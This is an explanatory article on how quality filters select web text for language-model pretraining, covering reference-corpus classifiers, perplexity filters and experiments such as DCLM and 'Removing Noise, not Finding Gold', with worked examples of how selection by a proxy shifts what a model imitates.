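# Quality filtering of language-model training data as selection by a proxy

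## What a quality filter does to a model trained to imitate text

A large language model is a program that predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict what comes next in trillions of words of existing text. This stage takes most of the computing power. Quality filtering happens before pretraining. The developers score the text they have collected with an automatic measure of quality and train only on the part that scores well.

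The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position in a text, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Training changes the model's internal numbers little by little to reduce the average loss.

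Next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. Suppose that in this text the word "Yours", at the foot of a letter, is followed by "sincerely" 70% of the time and by "truly" 30% of the time. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.76, because its loss is so high each time "truly" appears. The true frequencies give the lowest possible average loss. The same holds for every context in the training text, so lowering the loss pulls the model towards the distribution of that text, and in this sense the training is imitation. The loss contains no term for truth, usefulness or good style, so if a third of writers misspell a word, the best-scoring model misspells it a third of the time.

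The gap of 0.15 between the two losses above is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To find the divergence of p from q, one draws items from p, takes the natural logarithm of p(x)/q(x) for each, and averages. The result is in nats, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A model's average loss is the sum of the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and the KL divergence between the text and the model, which training can reduce. Real models never bring this divergence to zero, and developers train them further by other methods after pretraining, but pretraining still moves a model toward imitating whatever text its developers feed it.

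### Common Crawl, and why nobody uses it raw

Most of that text comes from the web, and most of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that anyone may use for free, including commercially (*CORTEX*, 2026). Common Crawl crawls the web repeatedly and publishes each round as a separate snapshot, or dump. A single dump can hold 2.3 billion documents, according to *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German-language model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) started from 104 dumps spanning 2013 to 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents in total.

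Much of the raw crawl is hardly writing at all. Some pages carry menus, cookie notices and phrases such as "items in cart", while others are spam, lists of numbers, or the same sentence over and over. Ettinger and colleagues, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, published a step-by-step account of what their cleaning rules removed. Rules against very short and very long documents removed 40% of the collection, a rule against pages with too few letters and digits removed another 22%, and a rule against internal repetition removed 12.5%. Of the documents that passed all the rules, 67% were exact copies of others, in part because the crawler returns to the same sites. A model trained on the raw crawl would imitate all this in proportion to how often it occurs.

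Developers also select text for a simpler reason. Even after cleaning, they often have more than they have the computing power to train on. For *GAPERON*, a French-English model family, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) had 4.7 trillion tokens of English web text after cleaning and deduplication, far more than their computing budget could use. Developers in this position have to choose which part to use, and they rarely choose at random.

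### How selection changes what the model learns

Call the unfiltered collection the pool. A quality filter gives each document x in the pool a number, its quality score, and keeps the document if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Write keep(x) = 1 for documents that pass and keep(x) = 0 for the rest. The share of the pool that passes is the retained fraction, k. The distribution of the text that remains is then

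p_filtered(x) ∝ p_pool(x) · keep(x)

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by k turns it into an equality. Every document that passes becomes 1/k times as common in the training data as it was in the pool, and every document that fails disappears. At a retained fraction of 1%, the survivors become a hundred times as common.

A pool of ten documents of equal length is enough to show the effect. Five are shop pages, three are forum posts and two are encyclopedia articles, and a filter has scored them as follows.

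| Kind of document | Quality scores | Share of the pool | Share after keeping the top four | Share after keeping the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | 0.9, 0.8 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Forum post | 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| Shop page | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |

A model that matched the whole pool would produce a shop page half the time when writing without a prompt. With a threshold of 0.6, which keeps four documents (k = 0.4), the same training procedure yields a model that produces a shop page a quarter of the time and an encyclopedia article half the time. The loss and the text of each document are unchanged, but each kept document is 2.5 times as common as before. The KL divergence of the filtered text from the pool is therefore ln 2.5, or about 0.9 nats.

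The filter changes more than the shares of the three kinds. The only forum post that survives is the one with the highest score, which may well mean that it reads least like a forum post. This model can still continue a forum thread that a user starts, but it was trained on only that one forum post. The stricter cut leaves it with none.

### The scale of the selection

Real filters remove far more than four in ten. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, reports that OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of its crawl data for GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

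Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured a more recent case, DCLM-Baseline, an open corpus of English web text whose recipe other developers have borrowed. They ran its published filtering code on a random sample of about 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, and 2.1% of the tokens remained. Keeping only English text would by itself leave 28.2%, and adding the other simple rules leaves 13%. Deduplication and a quality classifier then keep roughly one in six of those tokens, which leaves the final 2.1%.

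A figure such as "98% discarded" can mislead because it combines several kinds of decision. To judge how hard a filter selects from the fraction it retains, we also need to know which pool it started from. The German corpus in *From Data to Device* is an extreme case. Only 0.08% of the documents in one dump survive its whole pipeline, but the language filter alone removes more than 99% of the dump, because most of the web is not in German. Of the documents that pass as German, nearly one in ten survives.

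### Where the filter sits in a current pipeline

Developers now prepare training data in a fairly standard order. They extract the text from the page, apply simple rules, remove duplicates, and then score what is left with a trained model. *KORMo* (2025), on a Korean model, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) both describe this sequence. The *Olmo 3* report gives the most complete public account of it, since Olmo 3's developers released the data and code along with the model.

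The cleaning rules cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. Three passes of deduplication followed. The first removed exact copies and left 12.8 billion documents. The second removed near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers, and left 9.8 billion. The third removed long passages that also appeared elsewhere in the collection. This cut 14% of the remaining text but few whole documents, leaving a pool of 9.7 billion.

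These early steps change what "the distribution of human text" means. A notice copied across a thousand sites appears a thousand times in the raw crawl and once after deduplication. Neither count is obviously right for a model meant to imitate people. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality, which deduplication discards. They accepted the loss because they planned to repeat documents of their own choosing later.

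The developers made that choice last, with the quality filter. One small classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics, such as politics, health or games. Another, trained to recognize text that resembles chatbot conversations and forum explanations, gave each document a quality score. Within each topic, the developers ranked the documents by score and divided them into twenty equal tiers. They dropped the bottom 40% and repeated higher-scoring documents more often, up to seven copies for the best tier.

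In this filter, keep(x) is a weight from 0 to 7 instead of just 0 or 1, and the formula otherwise works as before. In trials with one-billion-parameter models, this weighting gave better predictions on question-answering, mathematics and code tests than a flat cut at the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5%. The developers also shifted the mix of topics strongly towards science and software. The training run used 3.15 billion web documents, about 1.2% of the number the crawl supplied. That percentage is close to the figure for GPT-3 five years earlier, but the process was quite different, and most of the removals happened before any classifier had scored a page for quality.

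### The score as a proxy

All these pipelines score documents at the same stage, but their developers disagree on what the score should measure. The Olmo 3 classifier measures resemblance to chat and explanation. Godey and colleagues wanted text that is accurate, clear and well written, and deliberately avoided scoring for educational value. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a Japanese model scored 24.5 billion web documents for educational value. Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something its users want but cannot measure directly. Roughly, they want text that will make the finished model better, but they cannot test billions of pages one at a time for that effect.

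A proxy can be accurate on average and still select the wrong documents. Yandex, the Russian technology company, describes such a case in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Its developers had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents, then trained two classifiers on those labels, one sixteen times the size of the other. The two classified documents about equally well but ranked them differently, above all among the documents that the larger one scored highest. Adding those documents to the training data brought the most consistent gains on benchmarks, and the developers concluded that the smaller classifier had been rejecting valuable text. Average accuracy did not reveal this because it covers all documents, while a filter that keeps a small fraction depends on getting the top of the ranking right.

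The same team used a search engine to find web pages that helped to answer factual test questions, and confirmed that training on these pages improved the model's factual scores. Only 35% of the pages were in their final training data. Their filters had thrown out 24%, a loss caused by selecting on a proxy. The remaining 41% had never been in the raw collection, which is itself a selection from the web.

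Goodhart's law gives a general reason to expect this kind of trouble. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it about monetary policy, and it holds that a proxy tends to become a worse guide to its target once people select for the proxy. In the simplest case, this happens without bad faith. If a document's score is its true quality plus some error, the documents with the highest scores will tend to be both good and overrated. The stricter the cut, the more the error matters. Gao suspects that this happens in aggressive filtering, with the surviving documents increasingly sharing the surface features of the text that the classifier uses as its standard of quality, whether or not they share its merits. Goodhart's law doesn't predict how strict a filter must be before this does real damage, so that has to be found by experiment.

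Goodhart's law is also why data filtering matters to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want. Researchers in that field have long worried that a system trained to maximize a measurable score will raise it in ways nobody intended. Some worry less about a model that copies what people write, reasoning that it has no score to maximize and so should inherit ordinary human behaviour instead of some strange optimum. A quality filter complicates this argument because it uses a proxy to select the text that the model copies. In the ten-document example, the scores appear nowhere in the model's loss, yet the model writes encyclopedia articles two and a half times as often as the people who wrote the documents in the pool.

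## Classifiers that score resemblance to a reference corpus

Many quality filters score a web page by how closely it resembles a reference corpus, which is text the developers already trust, such as Wikipedia. The developers label a sample of the reference corpus as positive and a random sample of the pool of web pages as negative. They train a binary classifier, a small model that outputs a number between 0 and 1, to tell the two samples apart. They then run the classifier on every page in the pool, use its output as the page's quality score, and keep the highest-scoring fraction.

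The labels record only which collection a document came from. Nobody judges its quality, so an excellent essay that lands in the random sample of the pool counts as a negative example.

The classifier must use little compute per document because it has to process billions of them. A typical choice is logistic regression, which represents a document as a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights. If "century" is more frequent in Wikipedia than in the crawl, it will probably get a positive weight, while a word like "checkout" will probably get a negative one.

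*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that a reference corpus is unlikely to contain examples of every kind of good text. A good page of a kind that the corpus lacks will tend to score low.

### GPT-3's random threshold

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 included a partial remedy for this. Its classifier, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), was a logistic regression on word counts. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books from the web, and WebText, a set of web pages that OpenAI had gathered by following links. The negative examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl. This simple method separates the two classes well, and a replica built for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), a study of school newspapers, correctly identified the source of unseen text about 92% of the time.

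Instead of using one fixed threshold, Brown and colleagues drew a new random threshold for each document. They kept the document if

random draw from a Pareto distribution > 1 − score

A Pareto distribution yields mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one. A parameter, α, controls how rare the large ones are. In the software library that OpenAI used, the probability that a draw exceeds t is 1/(1 + t)^α. OpenAI set α to 9 and kept a document with score s if the draw exceeded 1 − s, which happened with probability 1/(2 − s)^9. A document with a score of 1 was always kept. The probability was 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and 0.2% at 0.

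Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring documents, but also some that were unlike the reference corpus. They chose α to match the distribution of the classifier's scores on WebText. They report that this selection reduced the loss on a range of texts outside the training distribution.

The filter cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on the trusted collections themselves, which it sampled more heavily for their size. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of the filtered crawl.

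*The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, reused the random threshold and reported how much of its crawl data is kept at different settings. The filter keeps 59% at α = 1, 24% at α = 3, and 6% at α = 9. The dataset's developers chose 3 because it left them with the amount of text they needed. Gao later trained models at several of these settings to test whether stricter filtering is better.

### DCLM's choice of reference corpus

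OpenAI chose Wikipedia, books and linked web pages mainly on intuition about what good text is. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested such choices by fixing the model and training recipe, varying only the data, and comparing the trained models on benchmarks. Their work produced DCLM-Baseline, the corpus whose survival rate Mohri and colleagues measured.

Their classifiers used fastText, a library that represents a text by its words and short word sequences and is fast enough to run on an entire web crawl. They trained each one on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples. The negatives were a random sample of web text that had already passed cleaning rules. For the positives, they tried three conventional choices, including a mix close to OpenAI's, and a new one, text written as answers to instructions and questions. Each classifier selected the top 10% of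 the pool, and they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each selection.

| Reference corpus | Average over 22 tasks (0 = guessing, 100 = perfect) | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Mix similar to GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (an open counterpart to WebText) | 34.7 | 25.0% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. Most scores in the last column are too close to that for their differences to mean much. The average over 22 tasks is more informative. RefinedWeb, a public dataset cleaned with rules and deduplication but no quality classifier, scored 36.9 on that average at the same scale. Selecting pages for their resemblance to Wikipedia may therefore have been worse than using no classifier.

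The winning reference corpus is an odd model of good writing. It combines OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers for training AI assistants, with high-scoring posts that Li and colleagues took from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. So the filter ranks web pages by their resemblance to chatbot answers and popular forum explanations. This corpus won because models trained on the pages selected with it did best on the benchmarks, which means the benchmarks indirectly determined the choice of training text.

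Leaked exam questions do not seem to explain the gains. When Li and colleagues removed the overlaps with MMLU questions that they found in DCLM-Baseline and retrained, accuracy went from 51.8% to 52.7%. The type of classifier also matters. In a comparison using smaller models, text selected by a classifier built on a neural network's representation of each document gave a score of 27.2, slightly below the 27.5 for text with no quality filter. Text selected by the simpler fastText classifier gave a score of 30.2. Li and colleagues caution that they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between training runs, so the small gaps may be noise.

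Other developers have adopted this recipe, as in the Olmo 3 classifier. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models, lists OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 among its classifier's positive examples. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a dataset with a separate classifier for each of 20 languages. Some pipelines instead train the classifier to reproduce a language model's ratings, so the score estimates those ratings rather than resemblance to a reference corpus.

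### What an ideal classifier ranks by

Even a perfect classifier does not necessarily give its highest scores to the pages most typical of the reference corpus. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) show this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper from Apple at the machine-learning conference ICML.

Let p_ref(x) be the probability of drawing a text x from the reference corpus, and p_pool(x) the probability of drawing it from the pool. (Nait Saada and colleagues write p_HQ and p_LQ, for high and low quality.) The classifier trains on equally many documents from each source. Of all the copies of x that it sees, the share that comes from the reference corpus is therefore

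s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x))

The classifier's loss is lowest when it outputs exactly this share, for the same reason that a language model does best by matching the true frequencies of "sincerely" and "truly". Dividing the top and bottom by p_pool(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_pool(x)

r(x) is the likelihood ratio. The score increases with r, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by likelihood ratio. If the two training samples differed in size, every r would change by the same factor and the ranking would not change.

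Two kinds of text are enough to show what follows from this.

| | Occurrences per million documents in the reference corpus | Occurrences per million documents in the pool | Likelihood ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Text B | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.91 |

A high score means that a text is distinctive of the reference corpus, which isn't the same as being typical of it. Text A is four times as common as text B in the reference corpus, but text B ranks higher because it is so rare in the pool. If the reference corpus is Wikipedia, text A might be a short biography, which also turns up on company websites and fan pages. Text B might be the description of a beetle species, which is less common in Wikipedia but hardly exists elsewhere.

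The threshold distorts the result further. At 0.6, both texts pass, and A remains 20 times as common as B, as it was in the pool. At 0.8, only B passes. No threshold reproduces the four-to-one ratio of A to B in the reference corpus.

A different procedure would produce it. Suppose the developers kept every copy of B but only one in five copies of A, so that the chance of keeping a text is proportional to its likelihood ratio. The pool's proportion of 4 to 0.2 then becomes 0.8 to 0.2, or four to one. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The following formula, in which τ is the threshold on the likelihood ratio, shows how filtering differs from it:

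p_filtered(x) ∝ p_pool(x) = p_ref(x) / r(x) if r(x) ≥ τ, and p_filtered(x) = 0 otherwise

The filtered data contains no texts that score below the threshold. Among texts that pass, those just above the threshold are the most overrepresented relative to the reference corpus.

All this assumes an ideal classifier. A real classifier uses word counts or some other summary of the document, so it can at best estimate the likelihood ratio of that summary. Two texts with the same summary get the same score, even if they differ in quality.

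### Benchmarks improve while the reference corpus gets harder to predict

If filtering made the training data more like the reference corpus, a model trained on stricter selections should get steadily better at predicting that corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters. Their pool was RedPajama-V2, a web dataset of 32 trillion tokens. They tried five reference corpora:

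- OpenOrca, a set of three million instruction examples with model-written reasoning
- OpenHermes and ELI5 together, as in DCLM
- KnowledgePile, a million documents rich in factual knowledge
- openwebmath, a collection of mathematical web pages
- ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, with only about 2,250 examples

For each one, they trained a logistic regression on embeddings, lists of numbers (384 per document here) that a neural network produces to represent a text. They then trained language models on the top fraction k for various values of k, always keeping enough text that no model had to be trained on the same document twice.

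They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the reference corpus. Accuracy generally rose as k shrank, and it was highest when ARC-Easy itself was the reference corpus. The exception was openwebmath, where the strictest filtering lowered accuracy again, presumably because the selected pages were too specialized.

By contrast, for every reference corpus except ARC-Easy, a little filtering reduced the loss on that corpus, and more filtering increased it again. The loss was often lowest at a lenient setting. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the reference, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference corpus worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool, even though those models did better on the benchmark.

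Filtering the pool doesn't change the reference corpus or its entropy, so if a model's loss on that corpus rises as the filter gets stricter, the KL divergence between the corpus and the model is rising too. If the model has learned its training data faithfully, strict filtering has made that data less like the corpus it was supposed to resemble.

To find out why, Nait Saada and colleagues used the classifier to score the reference corpus itself. They divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by score and measured the models' loss on each. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top-scoring group and rose sharply on the bottom group. Averaging the loss over all ten groups gives the U-shape. The filter had in effect selected within KnowledgePile as well, and the models improved on the part of it least like the ordinary web.

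This hidden selection helped on the benchmark. The top-scoring groups were closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding space than the low-scoring ones. The researchers also further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on KnowledgePile, using either the whole collection or the same number of tokens from the top tenth. Only training on the top tenth improved the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy.

Nait Saada and colleagues attribute this to noise. The pool contains a lot of bad text, so the parts of a reference corpus that resemble the pool are likely to be the worst parts of that corpus. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't distinguish their explanation from another. The top tenth of KnowledgePile may help with school science questions because it is closer to school science, and the rest may be good writing about other things.

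### Filtering compared with copying the reference corpus

The derivation implies that importance sampling should match the reference corpus better than a filter does. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with CRISP, which sorts the pool into clusters of similar documents and samples from each cluster in proportion to its frequency in the reference corpus. With OpenOrca as the reference corpus, models trained on CRISP's selection predicted OpenOrca better, as expected, but models trained on the filtered data had higher benchmark accuracy. With ARC-Easy as the reference corpus, CRISP gave higher benchmark accuracy as well, since the reference corpus and the benchmark were the same.

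The OpenOrca result counts against a common justification for these filters, which is that developers would train on the reference corpus if it were large enough, and that filtered web text is the nearest substitute. The data that more closely resembled the reference corpus made worse training data, at least by the benchmark.

The researchers then tried to test the claim directly by comparing filtered data with a reference corpus big enough to train on. They had no such corpus, so they used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool and treated the result as the new reference corpus. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier to recognize this corpus and used it to select the top 1% of the pool. A model trained on that selection under the same conditions reached 53.8%.

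They take this as evidence that filtered data can beat even a plentiful reference corpus. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the reference corpus was itself filtered web text. They compared a model trained on a 20% selection with one trained on a stricter selection for much the same qualities, and their earlier experiments had shown that stricter selection tends to raise benchmark accuracy. A comparison with a large set of carefully edited books or articles would be more convincing.

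Li and colleagues came closer to testing this. They took several web datasets and replaced a third of each with text from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. This helped the weaker datasets, raising C4's average score from 23.7 to 25.9, but it lowered DCLM-Baseline's from 31.1 to 29.9. The result shows that trusted sources can be worse training data than well-filtered web pages, as measured by benchmarks. It doesn't test the same claim, because those sources were not the reference corpus for DCLM's filter.

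The mathematics and the experiments both bear on whether a model trained on filtered text imitates good writing. The reference corpus is the developers' example of good writing, but a strict filter selects text that diverges from it. A model trained on that text imitates the part of the web that least resembles the rest, in whatever respects the classifier can detect.

Some of those respects have nothing to do with quality. The documents in OpenOrca are shorter than those in RedPajama-V2, and the classifier trained on OpenOrca learned to give short documents high scores. Changing the document lengths in the OpenOrca sample did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues also chose shorter documents from the pool as negative examples, so that length no longer distinguished the two classes. The KnowledgePile classifier had no such bias. The researchers probably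 found this case because length is easy to measure. Other accidental differences between a reference corpus and a pool could affect the scores without anyone noticing.

### A test of whether the score measures quality

Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether the classifier's score measures quality more generally. They proposed a criterion called data-conditioning, which compares two models, one trained on a supposedly clean dataset and the other on a dirty one. The clean dataset is better conditioned if the model trained on it predicts the dirty text better than the other model does.

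A model trained on clean data can predict dirty data better than a model trained on the dirty data itself, because real training is imperfect and models can learn general patterns faster from cleaner examples. With perfect training this would be impossible, since the best way to predict a kind of text is to learn from that kind of text. If clean data gives better predictions of the dirty data, there is no reason to train on the dirty data, provided there is enough clean data.

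They first tested the criterion on data whose quality they could control, made by scrambling the order of the tokens in a chosen share of ordinary documents. A model trained on a less scrambled dataset mostly did better on a more scrambled dataset than a model trained on that dataset did. The dataset with no scrambling was an exception, but the criterion otherwise ranked the datasets much as one would expect. The ranking changed little between models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which suggests that developers could run the test on small models with little compute.

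With OpenOrca as the reference corpus, the classifier's scores failed the test because training on higher-scoring selections did not generally improve predictions on lower-scoring ones. The researchers also divided the pool into separate bands by score and compared every pair. Both the bottom 30% and the top 5% did worse than bands in the middle. Under this test, that means a model trained on middle-scoring pages can predict the top-scoring pages better than a model trained on those top-scoring pages. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse.

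A filter that fails this test can still be useful. Data-conditioning is one definition of quality among many, and a developer who wants high exam scores has no particular need for a model that predicts low-scoring web pages well. But the failure does mean that the classifier's score shouldn't be read as a general scale from bad text to good. Nait Saada and colleagues think the score reflects similarity of style or subject to the reference corpus. Consistent with this, no reference corpus was best on all their benchmarks, although OpenHermes with ELI5 did reasonably well on all of them. The best value of k also varied between settings, with no clear trend once they allowed for noise.

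### Removing noise or selecting for the test

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* argues that these filters help by removing bad text, and that the remaining text is useful because it is far from the bad text rather than close to the reference corpus. In a plot of the embeddings, the kept documents were well separated from the discarded ones but covered only part of the area that the reference corpus occupied. The paper recommends using small, high-quality collections to guide a filter instead of training on them directly, because such collections lack variety.

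Their results only partly fit this account. Benchmark accuracy generally kept rising as the selection tightened, and in the experiment with the enlarged reference corpus, the top 1% beat the top 20%. If filters mainly removed noise, the gains should level off once the noise is gone, and it is unlikely that most of the text between those two cuts is noise. Selection for resemblance to exam material would explain the continued gains more easily, and the researchers conclude that classifier filtering should only be seen as a way to align training data with benchmarks. Both effects may contribute, with noise removal dominating at lenient settings and benchmark resemblance at strict ones, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

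Another limitation is that most of the experiments used models with 350 million parameters trained on eight billion tokens, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The derivation of the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the size of the language model, but the interpretation of the U-shape does, because it treats the loss on the reference corpus as a measure of how far the filtered data has moved. That is strictly correct only for a model with unlimited capacity. A small model trained on a narrow selection may predict other text badly because of its limited capacity, and a larger one might do better. Li and colleagues found that datasets rank in much the same order when tested with small models as with large ones, with a correlation of 0.84 between models of about 400 million and seven billion parameters. This is some reason to trust the benchmark results,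 but it doesn't show whether the U-shape would persist in a large model.

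## Perplexity filters that score how predictable a text is

A perplexity filter needs only a language model, whereas a classifier learns from samples of both the reference corpus and the pool. Developers run the model over each page and turn its average loss into a score that ranks pages from predictable to surprising. They must then choose which part of the ranking to keep, and researchers have reached different conclusions about this.

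### Calculating perplexity

The perplexity of a text x is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln P(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all n tokens and P is the probability that the model assigns to a token given the ones before it. Suppose a model assigns these invented probabilities to the sentence "The bus was late again":

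| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| bus | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| was | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| late | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| again | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The average loss is 2.58, so the perplexity is exp(2.58), or about 13. A model that assigned equal probability to 13 options at every position would have about the same perplexity.

If the sentence ended in a rarer word with a probability of 0.0001, its perplexity would rise to 46. The same substitution in a page of a thousand tokens would raise the perplexity by less than 1%. A few odd words can therefore get a short text rejected, while a long text gets a high perplexity only if it is surprising throughout.

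### CCNet

Perplexity filtering of web text goes back largely to *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), which describes a Facebook AI pipeline for extracting text in many languages from Common Crawl. The pipeline scores text with a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it, using counts of short sequences in its training text. This model is much cruder than a neural network, but it needs little enough compute to run on a whole crawl.

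Wenzek and colleagues trained one of these models on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. They sorted the pages in each language by perplexity and split them into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. The head contains the pages that the Wikipedia model predicts best. Each language needs its own thresholds because raw perplexities are not comparable between models. The English model, for instance, had over forty times as much training text as the Gujarati one.

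Journalism and other well-written pages ended up in the head, while lists of keywords got high perplexities. But valid text with vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and posts on specialist forums, also landed in the tail. Wenzek and colleagues thought some of this text could be useful, so they removed nothing based on the score. (Gao describes their method as keeping a middle band, but the CCNet paper contains no such cut.) *CCMatrix* (2019), a project that mined the web for pairs of translated sentences, used the same pipeline but kept only documents with low perplexity.

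To test the score, Wenzek and colleagues trained word embeddings on each third of the English text and tried them on analogy questions. Accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail.

They also trained BERT, an early neural language model, on either Wikipedia or the head of the crawl. On an English test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Wikipedia model scored 82.8% and the crawl model 85.0%. The crawl sample was larger, at up to 21 gigabytes against 16, but this comparison is still more direct than Nait Saada and colleagues' because Wikipedia is a large collection of edited articles and was also the filter's reference corpus.

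### Probability without a comparison

CCNet and a classifier trained on Wikipedia both select for text that resembles Wikipedia, but they can rank two pages in opposite orders. The classifier ranks by the likelihood ratio, while CCNet ranks by perplexity, which depends only on a text's probability under the reference corpus.

In the earlier example, the classifier ranks text B above text A because B is so rare in the pool. A perplexity filter with an accurate model ranks A above B, if the two are equally long, because A is four times as common in the reference corpus. The perplexity score does not depend on how much of A the web already contains, and it is not adjusted for text that is easy to predict everywhere, such as a string of stock phrases.

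Keeping the texts with the lowest perplexity doesn't reproduce the reference corpus either, even when the scoring model is good. In the earlier example, 70% of letter writers end with "sincerely" and 30% with "truly". An accurate model has a loss of 0.36 on "sincerely" and 1.20 on "truly". If the letters are otherwise alike, a filter that keeps the most predictable half keeps only letters that end in "sincerely". The remaining text is more predictable than what people wrote, and a model trained on it would end every letter the same way.

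### Hard cases

*How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) gives perplexity rankings for individual web texts, computed with five sizes of T5, a family of neural language models from Google. The rankings run from 0 for the least predictable text in the collection to 100 for the most predictable.

| Text | Percentile across the five models |
|---|---|
| The same academic citation repeated in several formats | 97–99 |
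| Lines that read like a love song | 87–97 |
| A plumber's advertisement that keeps repeating his trade and town | 72–95 |
| A thread of cheerful holiday comments | 3–10 |
| A description of networking hardware for the Amiga, an old home computer | 1–3 |
| A notice of a photo exhibition about a river in Chennai | 2–3 |

These are some of the most extreme of the published examples, which the researchers chose to illustrate a rival method. They show what kinds of mistakes a perplexity filter can make, but not how often it makes them.

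The advertisement and the citation score well because a neural model predicts each token from all the earlier text, which makes repetition easy to predict. If "The bus was late again" appeared ten times in a row, and every token after the first copy had a loss of 0.05, the perplexity would fall from 13 to about 1.4. A 5-gram model uses only the last four tokens, so ten copies score about the same as one. CCNet also removes much of the boilerplate before scoring by deleting paragraphs that recur across pages. These paragraphs made up 70% of the text.

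The love song scores well because it consists of familiar phrases. A poem with unusual images would probably score badly, since an original phrase and a garbled one get the same score if the model gives them the same probability.

Informal writing can rank low or high. The holiday comments jump between writers and subjects and rank near the bottom, which matches what Wenzek and colleagues saw in CCNet's tail. But a short scolding of a daughter, in plain conversational English, ranks between the 63rd and 88th percentiles.

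Dialect is another problem for perplexity filters. In African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans, "she be working" means that she works regularly. A model trained on Wikipedia has seen hardly any examples of this construction, so it is likely to assign each use a low probability, however fluent the writer is.

Text full of rare terms, like the description of the Amiga hardware, tends to score badly too, but which terms are rare depends on the model's training data. Scientific papers may be hard to predict for a model trained on ordinary web pages but quite predictable for one trained on many papers. The model's training data therefore greatly affects which part of the scale is worth keeping.

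### The low end, the middle and the high end

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared keeping the text with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. They used models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters to score 7.6 billion tokens from a 2022 crawl that had already passed cleaning rules. For each scoring model, they made subsets of each kind, containing from 10% to 70% of the data. They then trained new models on these subsets, mostly of 124 million parameters, and measured each one's perplexity on unseen text from the same crawl.

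Keeping text with mid-range perplexity was the most reliable choice, and keeping text with the lowest perplexity was the worst. With the largest scoring model, a model trained on the middle half of the data had a perplexity 0.97% lower than one trained on all of it, and training on the middle 30% worked almost as well. Smaller scoring models worked less well.

These gains are small. The improvement reached 1.5% when the trained models had 1.5 billion parameters, but at that size even a random subset could beat the full dataset, so selecting by perplexity can't explain all of it. Results of this kind also vary by chance. In a small test reported in *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024), discarding 30% of the data at random gave a perplexity of 99.9 on an outside corpus, while discarding 40% gave 93.7, where lower is better. Discarding more data at random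 is unlikely to have caused that improvement.

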